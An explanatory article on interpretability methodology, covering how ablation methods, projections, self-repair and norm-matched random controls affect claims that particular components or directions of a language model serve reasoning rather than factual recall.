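# Norm-matched random controls in ablation studies of reasoning and recall in language models

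## What an ablation experiment tests and why it needs a control

An ablation study of a language model removes or alters one part of the model's internal computation and records which abilities fail. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, use ablation to work out what the parts of a network do. Some have used it to study the difference between recalling one fact and reasoning with several. If a model loses some part and can still state facts but can no longer combine them, that part seems to be involved in reasoning. To check this conclusion with a norm-matched random control, researchers disturb the same model by the same amount in a randomly chosen way and see whether the same abilities fail.

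### The forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of d numbers for each token, with d typically in the thousands. This vector is called the residual stream, written h. At the first layer, it encodes little more than the token's identity. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the model's most likely next token. One run from input to scores is called a forward pass.

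Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head assigns a weight to the current position and to each earlier one, and copies a weighted mixture of information from them into the current position. An MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) expands the vector at a single position into a much longer one, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and compresses the result back to d numbers. Only the heads can bring in information from other positions, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) lays out in its account of the architecture. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the bookkeeping as a sum:

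$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( a_k + m_k \right)$$

Here h₀ is the vector for the bare token, and aₖ and mₖ are what the attention heads and the MLP of layer k add. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can remove one term without removing the others. The later terms will still change, because each layer computes its contribution from the residual stream that reaches it. A change at layer 10, for example, alters the input to every later layer.

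The prompt "The number of legs on a spider is" is a single-fact recall task, because the model needs one stored association to continue with "8". Roughly, attention heads carry information about "spider" and "legs" to the last position, and MLP layers, which Barez and colleagues say are often where factual retrieval happens, supply the number.

"The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" is a two-hop question. The prompt leaves out the word "spider", so the model has to get from web-spinning to spiders and then from spiders to eight in one forward pass, without writing down the intermediate step.

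### Directions as carriers of concepts

If the model does go through "spider" in the second prompt, the residual stream must represent that concept somewhere. Single entries of the vector seldom match single concepts. Researchers usually assume instead that a concept corresponds to a direction in the d-dimensional space, meaning a fixed pattern across all the entries. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, how far h extends along the direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting some of the direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. They also warn that the model may represent a concept in other forms besides the direction that steers it.

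The spider prompt comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models. An experiment in the study suggests that the model does use "spider" as an intermediate step. The researchers found a direction for "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the residual stream and changed nothing else, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, swaps like this produced the answer matching the new intermediate in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

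Some researchers have looked for a direction that represents reasoning. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) discusses a claim by Hong and colleagues (2025) that a single direction governs the interplay of reasoning and memorisation, and does not dispute that one direction can separate reasoning questions from recall questions. But reasoning questions tend to be longer and differently worded, so a direction could separate the two kinds by wording alone. To learn whether the model depends on a direction when it reasons, researchers have to intervene on that direction.

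### What a removal can show

A component is anything in the forward pass that a researcher can intervene on, such as a head, an MLP layer, a learned feature, or a direction. Ablating a component means removing its contribution to the forward pass by setting it to zero, replacing it with something else, or deleting the part of h that lies along a chosen direction.

If removing C harms task T, this shows only that C was needed for T under the conditions tested. Those conditions include the model, the prompts, the layers and positions where the researcher intervened, and the method of removing C. A different substitute for C's contribution might have done less harm. C can also be needed for T without being where the model does the reasoning that T requires. For example, the model needs the heads that carry the token "legs" to the last position to answer either spider question, but nobody would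 say that those heads are where it reasons about animals.

An ablation that does no harm supports even weaker conclusions, because the rest of the network may compensate for the loss. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports an example in looped transformers, which pass the residual stream through the same layers several times. When a single direction was deleted during the second loop, the next loop could reconstruct it and the answer survived. When ten directions were deleted at once, the next loop could not reconstruct them all. Deleting one direction had therefore understated how much those layers carried. Ordinary transformers have no loops, but their later layers can still compensate for damage to earlier ones, which interpretability researchers call the hydra effect. So when recall survives an ablation, the model may have used a second route to the fact, and the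 ablated component may still take part in recall on an ordinary run.

### The argument from ablation to function

Claims about reasoning components go further than the modest inference. They usually have this form:

1. The researcher removed C.
2. Accuracy on two-hop questions fell.
3. Accuracy on single-fact questions held.
4. So C serves reasoning.

The experiment includes single-fact questions because, without them, a drop in accuracy on two-hop questions could mean that the model had stopped working altogether.

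Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, make an argument of this kind about Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers of 28 heads each. They wrote 30 recall questions, such as asking for the capital of France, and 30 reasoning questions, including translation puzzles in languages the model is very unlikely to have seen. They looked for layers, heads and neurons that behaved differently on the two sets. Disabling the components they labelled as reasoning circuits lowered performance by 14% on reasoning and 3% on recall, while disabling the recall circuits lowered it by 15% on recall and 2% on reasoning. A random ablation "of equal size" lowered it by 2% on each.

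The pattern is what we would expect if the two abilities ran on separate parts of the model, but each task has only 30 questions. One question is therefore worth 3.3 percentage points, so if the losses are in percentage points, a drop of 15 is four or five questions. Fartale and colleagues write that technical constraints on head ablations limited their causal tests, and in their longer discussion they call the validation by ablation "inconclusive".

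Even with clean numbers, two other explanations would compete with the conclusion that C serves reasoning.

One possible explanation is that the intervention was large enough to harm any fragile computation, whatever C contains. This can happen in at least two ways. First, models seem to store more concepts than they have dimensions, as Barez and colleagues explain, so the concepts' directions overlap a little. Removing a large part of h along one direction also removes some of every concept whose direction overlaps with it. Second, each component reads the residual stream after a normalisation step rescales it. An ablation that considerably shortens h changes that scaling, and therefore the weight of contributions that the researcher didn't mean to touch.

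*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted attention heads by the role they seemed to play in logic problems, such as retrieving a stated fact or passing it on. It then replaced the outputs of the top 8 to 64 heads in each role with their averages, and compared the damage with that from heads that had no role. In Qwen3, the heads with roles mattered far more than the others. In Mistral, accuracy fell sharply in both cases, and the paper describes that model as "globally sensitive". Without the comparison, a reader would have seen a steep fall in both models and might well have drawn the same conclusion about both.

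The other rival explanation is that the reasoning task was more fragile. The web-spinning question requires two correct lookups and the spider question requires one. A model may also be less sure of its two-hop answers to begin with, so that a slight loss changes them. In that case, almost any moderate disturbance would impair reasoning and leave recall intact. The crossed result that Fartale and colleagues report is some evidence against this explanation, because if reasoning were simply more fragile, ablating the recall circuits should have hurt it too. Most claims about reasoning components lack this evidence because they rest on a result in one direction only.

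The two rival explanations can also combine. If the ablation is a large perturbation and the task is easily disrupted, the whole pattern in steps 1 to 3 will appear even in a network with no reasoning component.

### What the control holds fixed and what it varies

A norm-matched random control tests the two rival explanations by making a change of the same size that doesn't target C. Suppose the target ablation, which removes C, moves the residual stream at some layer and position by a vector of length 12. This length is the perturbation norm. In the control, the researcher picks a random direction and moves the residual stream at the same layer and position by a vector of length 12 in that direction. The two changes are the same size but disturb different information, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions has little to do with any particular concept.

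The researcher then asks both kinds of question again. In an invented example, the target ablation lowers two-hop accuracy from 90% to 40% and single-fact accuracy from 95% to 92%. If random changes of the same length leave both accuracies near where they started, the size of the change cannot explain the drop. If they lower two-hop accuracy to 45% and single-fact accuracy to 93%, then almost any change of that size has about the same effect as removing C, and the result is no evidence that C plays a special role in reasoning. Running both tasks under the control shows how much more fragile two-hop questions are than single-fact questions when the damage is untargeted.

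Repeating the same operation elsewhere does not guarantee a change of the same size. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports that after the direction of the answer word was deleted, an ordinary Qwen model kept 53% of its answers, while two looped models, Ouro and Huginn, kept 19% and none. Deleting the direction of an unrelated word left every answer intact in all three. The paper concludes that the effect depends on which direction one removes, and it probably does. But deleting a direction removes only the part of h that lies along it. If h extends 12 units along the answer word's direction and half a unit along the direction of "bicycle", the first deletion changes h 24 times as much as the second. Unless the researcher also matches the lengths, the comparison cannot rule out the first rival explanation, that the size of the change caused the damage.

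*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a control that matches the size of the target ablation, though its direction was chosen rather than drawn at random. The model read a sentence that implied a country without naming it, for instance by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and was told to name either that country or a different one. The researchers then removed the direction for the implied concept in a band of middle layers. The model could still name the implied country, but when told to name a different one, it wrongly gave the implied answer about five times as often as before. The ablation thus impaired one task and spared the other, as in the argument about reasoning. To test whether any disturbance would do this, the researchers applied a change of equal magnitude along the direction of another concept in the same category. Errors rose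 only slightly, so the harder instruction's general sensitivity to disturbance explains at most a small part of the result.

Neuroscientists have long faced the same problem with lesions. Karl Lashley reported in 1929 that rats did worse in mazes roughly in proportion to how much cortex he had removed, and that where he removed it made little difference. If he had damaged only one region, he could easily have concluded that maze learning depended on that region in particular. Two kinds of control became common in lesion research. In a sham operation, the surgeon does everything except destroy the tissue, which controls for the effects of the surgery. A control lesion destroys a similar volume of tissue elsewhere to control for the effects of losing tissue in general. The norm-matched control more closely resembles the control lesion.

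Language models are in some ways easier to study than lesioned animals. The experimenter can undo an ablation completely, ask the same question with and without it, and try hundreds of random controls on one network, whereas a rat keeps its lesion and may partly recover during the study. But a control matched only for size has the same weakness in both cases. Damage to a cubic millimetre of brainstem matters more than damage to the same volume of most cortex. Similarly, the later layers of a network respond more strongly to changes along some directions than along others, so two changes of equal length can disturb the network by different amounts.

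## Choosing how to remove a component

When a researcher removes a component from a forward pass, the later layers still take a vector of d numbers as input at every position, so the researcher has to choose what replaces the component's output. That choice sets the size of the perturbation, and therefore the size of any matched control. It also affects how much of the damage comes from losing the component and how much comes from the replacement.

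### Replacing a component's output

Suppose component C adds the vector c(x) to the residual stream at some position when the prompt is x, and the researcher substitutes a vector r. The residual stream changes from h to

$$h' = h - c(x) + r$$

and the perturbation norm is ‖r − c(x)‖. The common methods differ in their choice of r.

Zero ablation uses r = 0, which removes C's entire output, including any part that is the same on every prompt. The later layers were trained with that constant part present, so removing it can disrupt them even if it carried no information about the prompt. The perturbation norm is ‖c(x)‖, the norm of the full output.

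Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a set of prompts, r = μ = E[c(x′)]. This keeps the constant part of the output and removes this prompt's deviation from the average, so the perturbation norm is ‖c(x) − μ‖. The average can still be an unnatural value. If a head writes one vector for animals and a very different one for countries, the mean lies between them, at a value the head never outputs.

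Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on another prompt, the donor, drawn at random: r = c(x′). The component does produce this value, but the value carries information about the wrong prompt, so a donor about the Louvre might insert "France" into a question about spiders. The norm of the change, ‖c(x′) − c(x)‖, varies with the donor, so researchers average over several donors.

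Counterfactual ablation uses a deliberately chosen donor prompt x̃ and sets r = c(x̃). For the web-spinning question, the donor might be "The number of legs on the animal that makes honey is". This replaces only what differs between the two prompts with the donor's version. The norm of the change, ‖c(x̃) − c(x)‖, is usually smaller than for a random donor because the prompts share most of their words.

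With Gaussian noise, r = c(x) + z, where each entry of z is an independent random draw with standard deviation σ. The sum still contains the original output, so the deletion is only partial. The length of z is close to σ√d when d is large, so the researcher can set it directly by choosing σ.

Optimal ablation uses a single constant for all prompts, as zero and mean ablation do, but finds it by training. Let M(x) be the intact model's prediction and M_r(x) its prediction with r in place of c(x). The constant is

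$$a^* = \arg\min_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_r(x),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

where the loss L measures how far apart the two predictions are and the average runs over the task's prompts. The constant deletes everything prompt-specific in C's output and inserts the value that disturbs the predictions least. Its perturbation norm is ‖a* − c(x)‖.

If V is the variance of C's output, E‖c(x) − μ‖², and all the prompts come from one distribution, the mean squared perturbation is V for mean ablation, V + ‖μ‖² for zero ablation, 2V for resampling and V + ‖a* − μ‖² for optimal ablation. The mean is the constant that gives the smallest mean squared change, so optimal ablation moves the residual stream at least as far as mean ablation by this measure, but does no more damage.

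An invented example shows how much the methods can differ on one prompt. Suppose a head's output is c(x) = (6, 2, 3) and its mean output is (6, 0, 3).

| Ablation | Replacement r | Change r − c(x) | Perturbation norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0, 0) | (−6, −2, −3) | 7 |
| Mean | (6, 0, 3) | (0, −2, 0) | 2 |
| Resample, one donor | (6, −1, 7) | (0, −3, 4) | 5 |
| Optimal | (5, 0, 1) | (−1, −2, −2) | 3 |

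A random control matched to the zero ablation would have 3.5 times the norm of one matched to the mean ablation of the same head, so calling a control "the same size" means little without specifying which ablation it was matched to.

### Damage from the replacement value

Li and Janson (2024) introduced the argument, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, that part of a measured effect comes from the replacement value. Researchers studying the importance of input features had raised a related worry, that blanking out a pixel or a word gives the model an input unlike any in training. Li and Janson separate two effects inside the model. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or leave the later layers with contradictory inputs.

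Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all use a replacement that is independent of the prompt, so they all delete the same information. Deletion therefore can't explain why one does more damage than another. A randomly drawn replacement can't do less damage on average than the best constant, so optimal ablation does the least damage of any method in this group. Li and Janson attribute any extra damage from the others to spoofing.

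They measured this in GPT-2-small on indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. For the median head or MLP layer, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. By this measure, spoofing caused about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation of a typical component. The method also affected which components looked important. The ranking from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, while the ranking from zero ablation had a correlation of 0.590 with it.

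Li and Janson then applied the method to factual recall in GPT-2-XL. They started from causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. In causal tracing, the researcher corrupts the tokens that name the subject (for example "Eiffel Tower"), restores one component's output from the intact run, and records how much of the correct answer's lost probability returns. Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject with Gaussian noise. Li and Janson instead used a constant that they trained on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest.

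The intact model gave the correct answer an average probability of 30.6%. Noise lowered this to 12.3% and the constant lowered it to 8.7%, even though training had favoured constants that kept the correct answer likely. Noise probably lowered it less because it leaves some of the subject readable. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last position recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, whereas no window of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Noise therefore produced a modest effect spread over many layers, rather than the concentrated effect in a few layers seen with the constant.

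Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may leave some spoofing, because every possible value of a component may convey information to later layers, and that the constant may activate mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. In a comparison of reasoning with recall, a researcher who fits one constant on two-hop questions and another on single-fact questions also intervenes differently on the two tasks. It seems safer to fit one constant on a mixture of both. The same concern applies to mean ablation, since the mean depends on the prompts used to compute it.

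Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, express what a replacement inserts as a dose. They paired true statements with false ones that differ only in the fact asserted, and studied neurons whose activation separates the two. If such a neuron has activation a on one prompt and a′ on its partner, then setting it to v gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

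A dose of +1 leaves the model intact, 0 removes the signal that separates true from false, and −1 reverses it. If a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, setting it to 4 gives a dose of 0 on both prompts. Setting it to 0 gives a dose of −4 on the true statement, which strongly reverses the signal, and +4 on the false one, which quadruples it. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can still be large for pairs with a small contrast.

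### Projecting out a direction or subspace

If the claim concerns a direction, replacing a whole component removes too much. For a direction with unit vector u, or a subspace whose orthonormal basis vectors are the columns of a matrix U, the researcher deletes only the matching part of the residual stream:

$$h' = h - (u^\top h)\,u \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = h - UU^\top h$$

This deletes whatever every earlier layer wrote along u, a change of length |uᵀh|, and leaves the perpendicular part of h alone. No donor prompt is involved, but the projection does set the coordinate along u to zero, and zero may be as unusual a value there as it is for a head. In the three-number example, the first entry is 6 on this prompt and 6 on average. Projecting it out changes the vector by 6 and may delete nothing about the prompt. A mean-centred projection avoids this by removing only the deviation from the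 average residual stream h̄:

$$h' = h - UU^\top (h - \bar{h})$$

A researcher can also project a direction out of one component's output, while other components can still write along it. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) gives the formula for an attention head, which multiplies an internal vector a by an output matrix W and adds Wa to the residual stream. Replacing W with W(I − uuᵀ), where u is now a direction in the head's internal space, removes exactly (uᵀa)Wu from the output. For a single component, this weight edit gives the same result as changing the activation during the forward pass.

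### What researchers currently use

The choice of method varies with the study's purpose. Counterfactual ablation has the strongest institutional backing for locating the parts of a model that perform a task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing methods of locating these parts across four tasks, including name identification, arithmetic and grade-school science questions. All its evaluations use counterfactual replacement, and its baselines include mean and optimal ablation. Following earlier work, Mueller and colleagues choose counterfactual replacement because it sets components only to values they would actually take on some input. Studies of reasoning directions more often use projection, and the study of propositional logic described earlier replaced heads with their means.

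Mueller and colleagues also warn that the partner prompt largely defines the task. If the partner prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment examines how the model prefers the right name to a random one, which is a narrower question than how it produces the right name.

This matters a great deal for claims about reasoning. Khemais shows that if a component writes an amount α(x) of some fixed vector, and each unit of that vector moves the output by β, then

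$$\text{effect of deletion} = -\beta\,\alpha(x), \qquad \text{effect of patching} = \beta\,\big(\alpha(\tilde{x}) - \alpha(x)\big)$$

where patching means inserting the value from the partner prompt x̃. Imagine a head that signals, on any two-hop question, that a second lookup is needed, with a strength of 10 on the web-spinning prompt and 9.5 on the honey prompt. Deletion removes all 10 units and patching changes the signal by half a unit. An experimenter who pairs two-hop questions only with each other could miss a general reasoning component entirely. Pairing "the animal that spins webs" with "a spider" would expose it, but those prompts differ in length, which makes it harder to decide which positions correspond.

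### Self-repair

With all of these methods, later layers can compensate for the removed component, as the first section mentioned. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues documented this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using 1,209 factual prompts and a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, 15 for each original prompt, and measured how much each of the other layers then contributed to the logit, or score, of the model's preferred answer. In their examples, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLP layers that normally lower that logit also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

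One early explanation for backup components was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages other parts to compensate. But DeepMind had trained this model without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They compare the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is the amount the head itself adds to that logit:

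$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" attributes perhaps 30% of self-repair after ablation to normalisation. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the residual stream, so the final normalisation step divides by a smaller number and amplifies the other components' support for the answer. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the divisor shrank in 90.66% of cases under resampling, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Part of the repair therefore depends on what the researcher substitutes for the head's output.

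Ahmad and colleagues dispute that later components respond at all to the loss of an ablated component. They measured 81 later directions at several ablation strengths, using a true-or-false task in four open models. The contributions of 68 directions changed roughly linearly with ablation strength, and 52 of those directions already opposed the ablated neurons in the intact model. On this account, the opposition is always present, and ablation only removes what it was opposing. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the effect in the cases they checked. This need not contradict Rushing and Nanda, because removing a head reduces the norm of the residual stream, while moving a neuron towards its value on a partner prompt may not.

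Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report related evidence in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution partly reversed the previous layer's on ordinary text. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more, while removing it often made the next layer write in the direction of the missing contribution. They caution that the effect of removal may have a separate cause. The main support for the straight-line account is one task with a one-word answer, and nobody has shown that the account holds for two-hop questions.

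Either account complicates an argument about reasoning. Self-repair may be stronger for recall than for reasoning. A model that loses a fact in its middle layers may have enough layers left to look it up again, but in a two-hop question the second lookup depends on the first, so fewer layers remain. Ablating a component that serves both abilities could then hurt reasoning more than recall, which would make it look like a reasoning component.

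Compensation may also be weaker for a random control than for the target. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched for backup heads in GPT-2-small by measuring which heads became more important after three known heads were removed. Their score ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage and change the output by a similar amount, the figure fell to about 40%, which is below chance, so the backups were specific to the heads they backed up. A target ablation may therefore trigger compensation that a random perturbation of the same size doesn't, in which case comparing the two would understate the target's importance.

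### One layer or a band of layers

Narrow ablations can be misleading. In the name-identification task, the model prefers the correct name to the wrong one by 2.57 logits. Gong and colleagues report that removing the three heads that copy the correct name to the output changes this margin by only 0.28. Removing those heads together with their eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, so testing the heads one at a time would have underestimated all of them.

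Ablation effects at different layers don't generally combine in a simple way. Khemais ablated a head and an MLP from different layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on three name prompts. The joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by 7% to 33% of their combined size, and Khemais found no rule for predicting the sign of the difference.

For a direction, there is an additional problem. Projecting u out after layer 10 doesn't stop layer 11 from writing along u again. Projecting it out only at the last position leaves copies at earlier positions, which attention heads can bring forward. So an ablation at one layer and one position tests whether the model needs the information at that point. To test whether the model can do the task without that information anywhere in a stretch of layers, the researcher has to remove it repeatedly:

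$$h_{\ell,t} \leftarrow h_{\ell,t} - UU^\top h_{\ell,t} \quad \text{for every layer } \ell \text{ in the band and every position } t$$

Removing the component at multiple layers and tokens blocks most routes by which the information could return in the same form, although the model may still encode it along other directions. It is also a much larger intervention, since with 10 layers and 12 tokens it changes the residual stream at 120 places.

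The sizes of these changes can't be measured from an intact run. Suppose that in the intact run h extends 12 units along u after layer 10, and layer 11 adds 3 more to make 15. In the ablated run, the first projection removes the 12 units and leaves nothing along u. Layer 11 then adds its 3 units, or perhaps 5 if it compensates, and the second projection removes only those. A control matched to the intact values of 12 and 15 would therefore be far too large at layer 11.

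The choice of ablation therefore depends on what the researcher wants to claim:

| Claim to test | Suitable ablation | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs the component's output in some form | Zero | Also removes the constant part, often with a large perturbation |
| The model needs what varies in the output between prompts | Mean | The average may be a value the component never produces |
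| The same, using only values the component really produces | Resample | Inserts facts from the donor prompt, and results vary between donors |
| The component carries one particular piece of information, such as which animal | Counterfactual | Misses anything the two prompts have in common |
| The model does worse without the component even with the best constant in its place | Optimal | The fitted constant may bring unused mechanisms into play |
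| Restoring a component repairs a corrupted input | Gaussian noise on the input, or an optimal constant | Noise leaves part of the input readable, and a constant needs fitting |
| The model needs a direction at one layer and position | Mean-centred projection | Later layers may rewrite the direction or use copies from other positions |
| The model needs a direction or subspace throughout a stretch of layers | Projection at every layer of the band and every position | The total perturbation is large and may harm any fragile task |

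## Building a random control that perturbs the model equally

When the target is a direction or subspace, the obvious control, projecting out a random one of the same dimension, usually changes the residual stream far less than the target ablation does. A short calculation gives the size of the gap.

### How much a projection removes

Suppose the target is a k-dimensional subspace, with an orthonormal basis in the columns of U as before. Projecting it out changes h by

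$$\Delta = -UU^\top h$$

Because the columns are orthonormal, UᵀU is the identity matrix, so

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 = h^\top U U^\top U U^\top h = h^\top U U^\top h = \lVert U^\top h\rVert^2$$

The perturbation norm is therefore ‖Uᵀh‖, the length of the part of h that lies in the subspace.

Now let V span a k-dimensional subspace drawn at random, with every orientation equally likely. The diagonal entries of VVᵀ always add up to k. Since the draw favours no direction, the average of VVᵀ must be a multiple of the identity matrix, and with d diagonal entries that multiple is k/d:

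$$\mathbb{E}\left[VV^\top\right] = \frac{k}{d}\,I \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert V^\top h\rVert^2 = \frac{k}{d}\,\lVert h\rVert^2$$

A random subspace thus removes a vector about √(k/d) times as long as h.

For example, a model might have a 4096-dimensional residual stream, with a residual stream vector of length 100 and a 10-dimensional target subspace that contains 8% of the vector's squared length.

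| Subspace projected out | Share of squared length | Perturbation norm |
|---|---|---|
| Target, 10 dimensions | 8% | 28.3 |
| Random, 10 dimensions | about 0.24% | about 4.9 |
| Random, 1 dimension | about 0.024% | about 1.6 |
| Random, 328 dimensions | about 8% | about 28.3 |

Ablating the target subspace removes nearly six times as much norm as ablating the random subspace of the same dimension. Drawing more random subspaces doesn't help, because the removed norm has a standard deviation of only about 1.1 across draws and almost every draw falls between 2 and 8.

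Real targets tend to hold far more than their share of the variance, since researchers look for directions along which activations vary. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), a direction fitted to annotations held between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variance in five transformer representations. Random directions held between 0.049% and 0.259% on average, and none of the 500 drawn for each representation held as much as the fitted direction. For a mean-centred projection, a direction's share of the variance determines the average squared perturbation.

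### Controls that equalise something else

Some studies give the random direction the same length as the target direction. This has no effect on a projection. For a vector v of any length, the change is

$$\Delta = -\frac{v^\top h}{v^\top v}\,v$$

Doubling v doubles vᵀh and the final v, and quadruples vᵀv, so the length cancels.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports that ablating a random direction "of equal norm" at all 80 layers of a model left the behaviour under study almost unchanged. The behaviour appeared on 19 and 23 of 50 items in two runs, compared with 21 and 23 without ablation. Both the fitted and the random direction were unit vectors, so "equal norm" seems to refer to the vectors, not the amounts removed. The random ablation changed the text of 42 and 44 of the 50 completions, so it did affect the model, but ablating the fitted direction may have removed much more.

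*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls random unit directions "norm-matched" and uses "energy-matched" for controls whose change at each token has the same norm as the target's. Only the energy-matched kind equalises the perturbation norm, so the terms can mislead. The paper tests whether models trained on images and text depend on a vision-language direction when answering text-only questions. Projecting that direction out of layers 0 to 7 of Chameleon-7B reduced accuracy by 15.2 percentage points more on a spatial task than on a logic task. Across 20 energy-matched controls, the difference averaged −1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.6, and none reached 15.2. The size of the change therefore can't explain the result. The size of the effect is less clear, because the paper elsewhere gives 32.0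 points for the same layers.

For the Qwen models in the same study, the controls were random unit directions without energy matching. In Qwen3-32B, the target's effect was 262.5 standard deviations from the random average. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small variance of the random results and treat it only as a pass. Controls that barely change h would produce such a small variance.

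A random subspace matched to the target only in its number of dimensions perturbs the model less than the target does, as computed above. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) projected such a subspace out of a residual stream with 5,120 dimensions, which lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour by only 0.7%. The paper acknowledges that a random subspace intercepts a share of about k/d, that its target intercepts a much larger share, and that it did not run a control to equalise them. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared concept directions with random ones in 472 pairings of a concept and a model. On average, ablating the concept direction removed 66.3% of the measured separation between texts with and without the concept, while ablating random directions removed about 1/d. This refutes the idea that deleting any direction would destroy the separation,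 which was the control's purpose, but it does not show what a random change as large as the target's would do.

A count-matched control for heads, neurons or whole layers can perturb the model either more or less than the targeted ablation does. *Thought Anchors* (2025) ablated up to 512 attention heads in a reasoning model as it worked on 32 mathematics problems. In each layer, the control ablated the same number of randomly chosen other heads. This equalises count and depth, but two heads in one layer can write vectors of very different lengths. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) found that removing random layers from a small Qwen model damaged its predictions more than removing the same number of targeted layers. When the targets were attention layers, mean perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was about 66 times as high with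 random removal, though this result came from five trials with a high variance.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) notes that removing neurons with large activations does more damage, whatever they encode. A few of its random neuron sets also happened to include neurons that the model depended on heavily, so the damage from random sets had a long tail.

### The matching procedure

To match the perturbation norm itself, the researcher measures the target's change and imposes a random one of the same length:

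1. Run the target ablation. At every layer ℓ and position t where it acts, record the norm of the change, n(ℓ, t) = ‖h′ − h‖, where h is the vector just before the intervention.
2. Draw d independent numbers g from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and divide by their length to get a random unit vector, w = g/‖g‖.
3. Scale it to the recorded norm: Δ = n(ℓ, t) w.
4. Run the model again on the same prompt, without the target ablation, and add Δ to h at the same layer and position.
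5. Do this for both the reasoning and the recall questions, then repeat everything with new random directions.
6. Check the norms that the model actually received.

*SteerCheck* (2026) generates its uniform controls by dividing a vector of normal draws by its length, which makes every direction equally likely. Drawing each entry uniformly from an interval would favour the diagonals. A covariance-matched control draws g differently, to answer a different objection. The number of draws needed depends on the statistical test, but a single draw cannot show how much random controls vary. The persona-subspace study drew its random subspace once. *DV-Lens* (2026), which edits a model's weights, also used one draw per setting, and warns that it has no measure of that variation for its 27.69-point gap between target and control.

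If the target intervention adds a vector, the researcher only has to change the vector's direction and keep its norm. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested whether models could report the position of an injected concept vector. As a control, it injected 600 random directions with the same norm at each position. Qwen then named the right position in 0.84% of trials, Llama in 6.71% and Gemma in none, all far below their accuracy with concept vectors.

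Step 1 records a norm for each position because two ablations can have the same total norm but differ greatly at individual positions. Suppose the target ablation changes h by 24 at one position and by 7 at another, which gives a total norm of √(24² + 7²) = 25. A control with norms of 15 and 20 has the same total, but it perturbs the second position almost three times as much. If the second position holds the word "legs", the control may disrupt the model's representation of the question in a way that the target ablation does not.

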